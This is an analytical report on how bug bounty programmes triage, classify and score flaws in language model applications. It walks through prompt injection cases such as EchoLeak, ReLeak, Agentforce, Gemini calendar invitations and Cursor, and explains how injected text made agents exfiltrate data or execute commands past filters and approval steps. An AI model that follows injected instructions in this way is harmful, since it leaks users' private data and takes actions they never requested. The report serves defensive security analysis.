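*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes triage from the judges' side in unusual detail. In August 2024, attendees at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

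This was a staged event in 2024, and OLMo was not a live commercial product. The organisers deliberately wrote unachievable claims into the model's documentation to give participants something to disprove. The judges sat in the same room and talked participants through problems with their reports, which companies with thousands of remote hunters could hardly do. The event's totals are therefore a poor guide to commercial programmes. The disputes over what counts as proof are more useful, because any programme for language model applications is likely to face them.

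To win money, participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its documentation, known as the model card. The judges assessed whether a finding was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare each assessment to a small peer review. Because there were 200 reports, the judges made quick checks first and gave a full review only to the reports that passed them.

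Most submissions were rejected at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The most common reason was that a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. The benchmark results in the model card already showed that OLMo and its safeguards sometimes failed, and one harmful answer doesn't contradict a published failure rate. If a card said that a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, a participant could challenge it by showing that the filter missed 30 out of 50 varied requests on some topic.

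Participants used to ordinary security work found this frustrating, since a single working exploit normally proves a software flaw. One security engineer first submitted single prompts that produced harmful output, but the judges did not accept them as sufficient. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could then mass-produce single jailbreaks for $50 each, so the judges stopped paying for them at the end of that day, although OLMo was no safer.

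The engineer objected to this change too, but went on to demonstrate systematic failures, which earned two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total the engineer made $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend that companies build their programmes around systematic flaws but still recognise single failures, with limits.

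The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not make an attack look reliable by submitting only the attempts that worked. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Participants had no way to mark each output as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues call the most powerful feature organisers could add. Without such labels, the log gives the number of attempts, but someone has to read the outputs to count the successes. Automatic scoring confused people more than it helped.

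Interpreting the outputs required judgement and sometimes specialist knowledge, which repeating the test could not supply. The judges had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted legal experts. Some content was illegal or taboo in one culture but acceptable in another. Sometimes a refusal would have been wrong if the person had a harmless reason for asking.

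OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model that checks requests and responses for harm. While processing the reports, the judges found that the event used WildGuard in a more permissive setting than they had expected. When WildGuard detected harm, the software ran OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. It did not insert a fixed refusal, so the safeguard depended on OLMo following the instruction, which it did not always do.

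Many of the reports reflected this setting, directly or indirectly, but the participants did not know about it. Part of the fault lay in how the software connected OLMo and WildGuard, but someone who read only the reports might conclude that OLMo was easy to jailbreak or that WildGuard was bad at detecting harm. Even careful participants could not have reported this, which is a reason for companies to add their own configuration records to the reports they accept.

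One accepted flaw concerned the model's documentation rather than a guardrail. A policy researcher noticed that the model card appeared to support using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to exclude this use, which resolved the contradiction with the documentation but did not stop OLMo from giving legal advice.

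### The flood of AI-written submissions

Language models have made plausible reports much easier to write, but checking them still takes staff time. Most evidence on how this affects triage concerns ordinary software, particularly open-source code, rather than language model applications.

The curl project ran its bug bounty from April 2019 until 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). LWN recounts the milder measures the project tried first. Stenberg added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but there were still too many bad reports.

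In March 2026 curl resumed accepting reports through HackerOne, without paying for them. Stenberg found that they arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, that almost all showed signs of AI use, and that most were very good. The share that described real vulnerabilities had returned to its level from before the flood. By late May, Stenberg reported, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and was under unprecedented pressure (quoted in Willison, 2026).

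The end of payments may have discouraged people who submitted unchecked AI output in the hope of a reward. AI models also improved over the same months, which may also explain the change. Stenberg polled other open-source projects, unscientifically, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Curl's decision to stop paying can't explain the trend at those projects, so better AI tools probably explain much of the change.

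Google's experience with its open-source programme was worse. In March 2026 it complained of reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a bug, and began requiring stronger proof, such as reproduction in its automated testing service OSS-Fuzz. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presents this as a ban on AI-generated reports, although the Google statement it quotes only asks for better evidence. The new requirement evidently wasn't enough, since invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers by the time Google paused the programme in October, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

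Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google considers the vast majority of the automated submissions invalid and plans an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme had paid up to $31,337 for a serious flaw. That may be why it attracted more speculative reports than curl, which by then paid nothing.

In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, an interview from spring 2026, Sprague said that reports across HackerOne's platform had risen 76% in a year and that the share of valid ones "has held steady". Sprague concluded that the increase reflected real vulnerabilities and not just noise.

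A steady valid share is compatible with overloaded triage. Suppose a programme received 100 reports last year, 15 of them valid. If reports rise by 76% and the valid share stays the same, the programme has about 26 real flaws to repair and 150 bad reports to reject, up from 15 and 85. Sprague's figure is also an average over many programmes, so it could hold steady while some of them were flooded. HackerOne's commercial interest in bounties is another reason for some caution about the figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

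Valid reports may also be less serious than before, even if their share of submissions is steady. Sprague later told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts had risen 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. If valid reports rose by about 76%, the average payment for each fell by more than a quarter. This calculation is rough, since the two figures may cover different periods and some programmes pay nothing, but it fits Sprague's expectation that routine findings will become harder to earn money from.

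At the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, the difficulty was more in fixing the flaws. The programme paused its payouts in the spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes a HackerOne statement that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, lost the money for its rewards but continued to triage reports.

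Other companies have restricted who can submit reports and how many. When GitHub (2026) split its bounty in July, it cut the public reward for a critical flaw to $10,000 and offered $30,000 or more in a new invitation-only programme. Hunters qualify for an invitation with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. In the public programme, hunters whose HackerOne record falls below a threshold can submit only a limited number of reports, and newcomers can submit up to four. Apple has limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once, according to 9to5Mac. It blocked submissions from Bynario, a seven-person security start-up that uses AI tools, after the start-up reported five bugs this year. After the Financial Times covered the case, Apple began reviewing Bynario's findings, including a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full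 control of a Mac.

Submission limits based on a hunter's record could be especially hard on people who report flaws in language model applications. Suppose a programme's staff test every report ten times and reject those they can't reproduce. A newcomer who submits four real flaws, each of which works 10% of the time, has an 82% chance of at least one rejection. Stating the measured success rate would help by giving staff a reason to make thirty attempts instead of ten, which would cut the chance of missing each flaw from 35% to 4%.

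## How reports are sorted and rated

Once the booking company accepts the hotel review report, its staff have to file it under a type of flaw, and at least three labels would be correct. They could classify it by entry route as an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text came in through a review. They could classify it by effect as a disclosure of personal data, because a stranger received the customer's itinerary. They could also classify it by missing control as an excessive permission, because the assistant could email anyone without asking the customer. The flaw that the company later announces as its most common will depend on which kind of label it used.

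### The schemes in use

The best-known scheme is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three categories as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an application more power to act than its task needs). The hotel review fits all three. Lower on the list are misinformation, which is another effect, and improper output handling, which is another missing control. The overlap does little harm in a guide that teaches developers what can go wrong, but it makes reports hard to count by category.

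The platform Bugcrowd has its own Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, which gives each type of flaw a default priority from P1 (most urgent) to P5. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.19.1)* describes the current version. Version 1.12 added the AI categories in December 2023, and Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* explains that they deliberately overlap with OWASP's. Version 1.12 rated prompt injection P1 and excessive agency P2, so a hunter who filed the hotel review as an injection would have started one level higher than one who filed it as excessive agency. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.14)* records the addition of a category for biased output, so the taxonomy also covers some harms that involve no stolen data.

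On HackerOne, hunters must pick a "weakness" when they submit a report, and the company's team can change it later. According to HackerOne's *Weaknesses*, the options are a subset of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable. Each programme can disable or hide options. If a programme shows no reports of a weakness, hunters may have found none, or the form may not have offered it.

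The catalogue's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, covers only software that builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's text from the developer's instructions. In version 4.19.1, MITRE's *CWE-1427* notes that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a different entry. The hotel review could therefore fall outside the only weakness that lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term.

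MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It divides an attack into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). In *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07, the hotel review attack would involve indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), then AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053), and finally the tactic of exfiltration, or getting the data out. Jailbreaks have a separate entry, AML.T0054. An ATLAS classification describes a single attack well, but one attack can use several techniques, so a count of techniques will exceed the number of reports.

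ATLAS also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it moved to monthly releases and that one project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. In November 2025, ATLAS added a sub-technique for injections that lie dormant until a user's action or some event triggers them. Analysts could not have used that label before then, so if a chart showed triggered injections rising since 2024, part of the rise would come from the label's introduction.

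### Ten reports with three different leaders

The table below lists ten invented reports about the travel assistant. Each has one route, one effect and one missing control.

| | What happened | Entry route | Effect | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hotel review makes the assistant email an itinerary to a stranger | Indirect injection | Personal data disclosed | Permission limit |
| 2 | A calendar invitation makes it cancel a booking | Indirect injection | Unauthorised change | Confirmation |
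| 3 | A web page makes it recommend a fake hotel | Indirect injection | Harmful content | Output filter |
| 4 | An email makes it put booking details into a link to an outside site | Indirect injection | Personal data disclosed | Output filter |
| 5 | A user gets it to show another customer's booking | Direct injection | Personal data disclosed | Permission limit |
| 6 | A user gets it to approve a refund | Direct injection | Unauthorised change | Permission limit |
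| 7 | An innocent question brings up another customer's passport scan | Ordinary use | Personal data disclosed | Permission limit |
| 8 | A user gets it to explain how to make a dangerous chemical | Jailbreak | Harmful content | Output filter |
| 9 | Changing a number in a web address opens another customer's chat | Web request | Personal data disclosed | Permission limit |
| 10 | A user gets it to apply a staff discount | Direct injection | Unauthorised change | Permission limit |

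When the reports are sorted by route, the most common failure is indirect injection, with four reports. When they are sorted by effect, it is disclosure of personal data, with five, two of which involved no injection. When they are sorted by missing control, it is excessive permission, with six. Each ranking would suggest a different repair. A company that looked only at routes might buy a better injection classifier, which would not fix the passport scan case.

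The counts also depend on how broad the categories are. If the company merges direct and indirect injection, "prompt injection" has seven reports instead of four. If it follows NIST and treats a jailbreak as a kind of direct attack, the number could rise to eight.

If staff can attach several labels to a report, the same report can be counted more than once. Under a list modelled on OWASP's top three categories, seven of the ten reports involve prompt injection, five disclose data and six involve excessive permission. That makes 18 labels, including three for the hotel review and none for the jailbreak. Each percentage (70%, 50% and 60%) is correct, but anyone who adds the categories together would count 18 flaws in ten reports.

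The number of flaws in one report can be a matter of judgement. Google reserves the right to decide that a single report contains several bugs, or that several reports are so closely related that they earn one reward. A programme's counts of reports, flaws and rewards can therefore differ.

### Scoring the hotel review with CVSS

Staff also rate the flaw's severity. The standard method for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics. The choices here are reasonable for the hotel review.

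| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The stranger posts the review over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can post a review |
| User interaction | Required | The customer has to ask about hotels |
| Scope | Unchanged | The rater treats the assistant and the mailbox as one system |
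| Confidentiality | High | The itinerary shows when the customer's home will be empty |
| Integrity | None | The attack alters no data |
| Availability | None | The service keeps running |

Each value corresponds to a number. When the scope is unchanged and the impact is above zero, the score is

$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. The first term measures impact. High confidentiality impact counts as 0.56 and the other two impacts as 0, which gives 3.60. The second term measures how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84. The total is 6.43, so the score is 6.5, which is a medium severity.

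Another careful rater could disagree with several of these values. The customer only used the product as intended, so the rater could set user interaction to "none", which raises the score to 7.5. Or the rater might consider the loss of one itinerary a low confidentiality impact, which lowers the score to 4.3. If the rater also thinks the attack is complex, because the stranger can't control which reviews the assistant retrieves, the score falls to 3.1.

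A stricter rater might choose no user interaction, keep confidentiality at high, and decide that the flaw crosses into a separate system because another company runs the mailbox. The rater could also count sending an email in the customer's name as a low integrity impact. Those values give a score of 9.3, so the same report can be rated anywhere from low to critical. Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, resolves part of this disagreement by distinguishing passive from active user interaction, but raters still have to judge how bad the loss of an itinerary is.

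### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS has no metric for success rate, so an injection that works every time can get the same score as one that does the same damage but works once in ten attempts. Attack complexity is the closest metric, but in practice raters tie it to particular obstacles. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, compares HackerOne's scores for ordinary software flaws with NVD's own. In six cases HackerOne chose high complexity and NVD chose low, explaining each time that its analyst had identified no race condition (a dependence on exact timing), no secret specific to the installation, and no interception of traffic. A model's random choice of tokens is none of these, so by that reasoning an unreliable injection would still count as low complexity.

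MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual", since they depend on the application around the model. The booking company can manage to score its own assistant because it knows which tools are connected. Scoring is much harder for a company that supplies a model to a thousand others. CVSS lets each of those customers adjust a score to its own circumstances, but published totals normally use the unadjusted score.

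CVSS fits content harms worst of all. The jailbreak in the table of ten reports discloses none of the company's protected data, changes nothing and interrupts no service, so all three impact metrics are "none". A flaw without impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. A rater could try to raise the score by treating the dangerous answer as a loss of integrity, but that metric is meant for tampering with data.

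YesWeHack, a bug bounty platform, rates reports about guardrails without using CVSS. Its triage staff judge how harmful the behaviour is in that deployment, how reliably they can reproduce it, which users it could affect, and whether realistic use could trigger it. In one of its examples, a jailbroken healthcare assistant gave detailed and dangerous advice on self-medication. The same answer from the travel assistant might do less harm, because fewer customers would ask it about medicines or trust its answers.

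An OWASP project, the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, proposes a dedicated score on the grounds that CVSS doesn't adequately capture crafted inputs that manipulate a model, or behaviour that shifts with retraining and small changes of wording. That criticism seems right. But a score with more factors gives raters more to disagree about, and a single number still wouldn't show whether a flaw was rated low because it does little harm or because it rarely works.

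### Microsoft's and Google's own scales

Microsoft rates AI flaws by their consequences and by what the victim has to do. A prompt injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions as that user, is Critical if the victim does nothing and Important if the victim must click at least once. The injection in the hotel review would probably be rated Critical, since the customer only asked for a hotel. If the booking company added a confirmation step and customers approved the email without reading it, the same injection would be rated Important.

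Microsoft (2023) classed injected text as a vulnerability if it instructed the model to do a completely different task, but not if it only added irrelevant information. Under the current table, the injection must also have a specific security impact.

The category staff choose can change a flaw's rating. If a hunter types something that makes the assistant reveal another customer's messages, staff could file the flaw as a prompt injection that needs no action by the victim, which is rated Critical, or as "input extraction", which is rated by how confidential the messages are and goes no higher than Important.

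Microsoft doesn't give content problems a severity rating. Its staff decide only whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. For instance, a report of dangerous chemical information that isn't publicly available can be in scope. A chart of Microsoft's AI reports by severity would leave out that report, though it may be among the most harmful.

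Google's abuse programme, which handled AI flaws until October 2025, uses a grid of impact and probability, each rated high, medium or low. Impact covers harm, such as privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of users at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and on whether the victim is likely to notice.

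For the hotel review, Google's staff would probably rate the probability as high, because the stranger needs no information about the customer and the customer may never look at the sent mail. The impact is less certain because it depends on how many customers have connected a mailbox. If only fifty people were testing that feature, Google's method would probably lead to a lower impact rating. Microsoft's categories don't include the number of users. Neither company's criteria include a measured success rate, but Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its staff have some room to consider reliability.

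### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can be misleading. If two people each label nearly every report "low complexity", they will agree most of the time even if they choose without reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 therefore means agreement no better than chance.

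NVD's comparison with HackerOne has enough detail to calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The two organizations gave the same attack complexity to 11 of 17 flaws, or 65%. HackerOne rated seven flaws as high complexity and NVD rated one, so chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and kappa is only 0.16. This figure is rough because it is based on 17 flaws, and attack complexity was the metric they disagreed on most often. Across all eight metrics, they matched on 112 of 136 values, or 82%, but they matched on every metric for only one flaw.

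Some of the disagreement comes from missing information rather than different judgement. In six of the 24 mismatches, NVD's analyst rated the impact high because the description listed no limiting factors. HackerOne had rated it low, and may have known of limiting factors that were missing from the published record.

No published study appears to measure how closely raters agree on reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues' kappa of 0.82 was for sorting passages of company policy, where the text usually names the flaw. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) discusses a kappa of 0.20, but this compares a survey of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 labelled incidents, and doesn't measure whether two people would label the same report alike. Its 90% confidence interval, from −0.16 to 0.57, is also so wide that it includes both chance and moderate agreement. RockCyber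 attributes the low figure partly to categories that don't match, since incident databases mostly record a flaw in a specific version of a specific product.

Severity ratings of ordinary flaws can be inconsistent. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% gave a different severity. Scores can also differ between databases. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a flaw that NVD scored 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored 5.5.

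Some of these differences are systematic. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that different types of organisation tend to score differently. If that also holds for AI flaws, a difference in average severity between two companies' programmes may partly reflect who did the rating. Raters could well agree less about AI flaws, since they face the same disputed metrics and also have to deal with random outputs and harmful content. But simple cases, such as one customer reading another's bookings, may be no harder to rate than in other software.

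Automation may make ratings more uniform without making them more accurate. According to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026), customers who opt in have been able to get suggested CVSS values based on a report's category since March 2026. This would reduce random differences between raters, but a wrong category would lead to a wrong suggestion every time.

Language models also misjudge severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which studies these errors in bounty reports, cites an experiment by Jafarikhah and colleagues in which six families of models scored more than 31,000 flaws. The models tended to make the same mistakes, which Jafarikhah and colleagues attributed to vague descriptions. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

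### The minimum for a comparable record

A company could avoid most of the sorting problem by recording the facts behind each label, so that readers can sort the reports themselves. Six fields would be enough for many comparisons.

| Field | Entry for the hotel review |
|---|---|
| Route | Instruction in a public review that the assistant retrieved |
| Component | The orchestration code, which acted on the model's output |
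| Failed control | Permission to email any address without confirmation |
| Effect | A stranger received one customer's itinerary |
| Reliability | 12 successes in 40 attempts, each in a new conversation |
| User action required | Asking for a hotel; no click or approval |

If each report had separate entries for route, effect and failed control, a reader could rank the ten invented reports in all three ways and still count each report once. The component is also worth recording separately from the failed control, because it indicates who has to make the repair. The booking company can change its own orchestration code, but it has to ask its supplier to retrain the model.

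Reliability needs both numbers, because "30%" could mean three successes in ten attempts or 300 in a thousand.

The entry for user action should describe what the victim did, because a bare "yes" wouldn't let a reader apply companies' different rules. GitHub's *Raising the bar* generally excludes attacks in which the victim chose to open a crafted file, whereas under Microsoft's scale a click lowers the severity but doesn't by itself exclude the flaw.

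Staff would still disagree about some fields. One person might name the model as the component that failed in the hotel review, reasoning that it should have ignored the instruction. To measure how often staff disagree, a programme could have two people independently complete the record for a sample of reports. It could then publish the kappa for each field.

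## What reports show about injected instructions and data access

Researchers have reported failures like the hotel review attack in products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Salesforce and others. The hostile text arrived in emails, calendar invitations, project files and web forms. Nearly all of these reports describe a chain with four links:

1. Untrusted content enters the model's input.
2. The model treats some of it as an instruction.
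3. The application has private data or powers that the attacker lacks.
4. An outward channel carries the data to the attacker, or an action does the harm directly.

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He doesn't list the model following the malicious text as a separate condition, presumably because a model that reads enough of it will eventually follow some. A defender has to remove only one of these conditions to stop the attack.

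### EchoLeak, link by link

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the final repair came in May and the public disclosure on 11 June.

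The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so the finders call the flaw "zero-click". The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that led the retrieval component to select the email. The model then wrote an answer that included an image with confidential data in its web address. The victim's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

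| Link | What happened in Copilot | Control that would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Content enters | The retrieval component put a stranger's email beside internal files | Keep outside email out of answers that draw on internal files |
| Model obeys it | The injection classifier passed the email, and the model followed it | Mark outside text clearly; improve the classifier |
| Private data is in reach | Copilot could read whatever the employee could read | Withhold confidential files while outside text is in the input |
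| Data gets out | The browser loaded an image from an address that the model had written | Load no images from such addresses |

The control for the second link is the least reliable. In the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the instructions in the email could pass for a request to its human recipient. People often use work email to ask each other to find a file or summarise a project, so a classifier strict enough to stop every malicious email worded this way would also stop many legitimate ones.

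At the third link, no component exceeded its permissions. Anyone may email an employee, and Copilot had permission to read that employee's files. The mistake was letting the email control what Copilot read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral propose access control based on provenance, in which the application tracks where each piece of text came from and limits what that text can reach. This would have stopped EchoLeak even if the model had been completely fooled, but it has the same drawback as David C's rule about privileges, which is that some legitimate requests would also fail.

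Two guardrails failed at the fourth step of the attack. Copilot's filter removed outside links from its answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, which should have blocked the request to the attacker. However, one of those sites was a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the browser allowed the request and the service passed it on to the attacker.

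The attack was also hard to notice, because the model followed an instruction not to cite the email as a source. The orchestration code puts the documents into the input, so it could list them without relying on the model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the position of a control matters. Suppose the classifier misses half of such emails. For each question an employee asks, retrieval selects the email 30% of the time, and the model then obeys it 40% of the time. The chance of a leak on the first question is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak over twenty questions is

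$$0.5 \times \left[1-(1-0.3\times0.4)^{20}\right] \approx 46\%$$

Training the model to follow injected instructions half as often, 20% of the time, lowers this figure only to 35%, because the email stays in the mailbox and each new question can trigger its instructions again. Code that reliably stops the data from being sent out lowers the figure to zero.

INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity agency, gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the same as the strictest rating for the hotel review. Aim Labs demonstrated the data theft, but nobody has produced evidence that an attacker carried it out, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known weaponising of a prompt injection to steal data from a live product, but "weaponising" is too strong a word for a demonstration. Willison's description of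 it as an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products" seems closer to the truth, although EchoLeak was new in not requiring the victim to click.

Ravia's account doesn't mention a bounty. It advertises Aim's product for blocking such attacks, which is a reason to read its broader claims about the industry with some caution. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published an advisory, so the evidence for the technical findings doesn't come from Aim alone.

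### Closing one exit at a time

The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, returned to Copilot the following year. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click chains on 3 December 2026. Each began with an email, and they differed in how the data left. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the exits:

- Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image from an address that contained the data.
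- Copilot saved a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link.
- Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an environment meant to have no network access, sent the data out directly.

Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. It patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, again on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers.

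In the Bing chain, an approved Microsoft service passes a request on to an outsider, which is nearly the same trust error as in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. One service that forwards requests this way can make the whole list unsafe, so someone has to check what each service does with an address it receives.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes an attack on Copilot's search feature. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot interpreted part of the link's address as an instruction. It then searched the victim's data and put the results into outgoing requests. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for unusual traffic to Bing's image service, so the attack probably sent data out in much the same way as the Bing chain. Microsoft has fixed this vulnerability too.

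Faisal quotes the finders' verdict on the year after EchoLeak: "too little progress has been made." That is fair about the second link, since Microsoft's injection defences did not stop any of the three new chains. But we can't tell from the reports whether Copilot became easier or harder to attack overall, because they leave out how long the team searched. Copilot also gained features. Displaying images, saving files and running code are useful to customers, but each gave attackers another way to get data out.

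Salesforce had a similar problem with Agentforce, its product for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies have a website form where anyone can ask to be contacted, and the entries go straight into the customer database. In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs hid instructions in such an entry without logging in. When an agent later processed the record during routine work, it looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The attack required no action from the victim, and Salesforce's filter for untrusted links did not prevent it.

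Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished repairing the filter on 18 August. Poireault mentions no bounty. The repair blocked the route by which data could leave, but Zenity pointed out that an attacker could have used the instruction to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical installation, this includes the company's accounts and contacts. A query tool with narrower access would have limited the damage however the data left. An agent that sorts new enquiries probably doesn't need to look up other customers' deals.

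### When the model's output becomes an action

Some attacks can cause harm without extracting data, by making the application itself take harmful actions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on three versions of Google's Gemini assistant through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. The victim had to do something ordinary, such as asking Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini then read the invitation, and the injected text influenced which tools it used next.

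The paper demonstrates 14 attacks. Some deleted calendar events or leaked emails. Others opened a window and turned on a boiler in an apartment with connected devices, or streamed video of the user through Zoom. The trust error was in letting the same model read the invitation and plan which tools to call, which meant text from the calendar could lead to commands for the home. A rule in the orchestration code could have required a separate request from the user before opening a window, since a question about Tuesday's meetings gives no reason to open one.

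Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. The paper gives no payment amount. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and adding classifiers to detect injections, and it deployed these measures to all users before the paper came out. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, but the researchers had recorded the attacks on video, though only on their own accounts.

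The paper rates 73% of the threats it analysed as high to critical risk, falling to between very low and medium once defences are in place. Nassi and colleagues estimate how likely an attack is by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. The hotel review attack would score 3 on the first five, since anyone with a laptop could post the review in an afternoon, and 2 on the last. The average is 17/6, or 2.83, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The rating therefore measures how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often the model follows the injected instructions or how many people try the attack.

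Coding assistants have even greater powers because they run on a developer's own computer. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps a settings file that lists the helper programs connecting the agent to services such as the chat platform Slack. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how Aim Labs used a message in a public Slack channel to make the agent add an entry to this file. Cursor immediately started the program named in the new entry, so the attacker could run any command with the developer's privileges. The developer only had to let the agent read messages from the channel.

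The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), attributes the vulnerability to Cursor's approval step. Cursor required the developer's approval to edit an existing sensitive settings file, but not to create a new one. Abu adds that even a suggested edit took effect before the developer could reject it. In both cases, the editor treated a file written by the model as though the developer had written it. Cursor received the report on 7 July 2025 and merged a patch the next day. Abu does not mention a bounty.

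According to SecurityWeek, Cursor's advisory treats the missing approval as the flaw and the injection as a separate problem that an attacker could combine with it. This division seems sensible because only the approval step can be fixed completely. The repair still had a gap, however. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-59944* describes a later flaw in the protection of the same kind of file, which arose because Cursor and some operating systems compare file names differently. Cursor fixed it in version 1.7.

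Amazon's coding tool Kiro had a comparable flaw, although the attack took more steps. In The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), the security company Mindgard explains that text in a project could make the agent read private information from the computer and write it into Kiro's settings. Another feature then acted on the changed settings and sent the information to an outside server. Mindgard says the failure "occurs across the entire sequence". Reading a file, changing a setting and contacting a server are all normal in a code editor, so a check that examines each step separately could approve them all.

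The Kiro attack worked only if the user opened the hostile project in a particular way and then sent the agent a message, which could be about anything. It worked whether the user had marked the project as trusted or untrusted. Amazon fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January 2026, and the details came out in August. The published account has no mention of a bounty. GitHub might not have counted a similar problem as a flaw, under its rule on crafted files.

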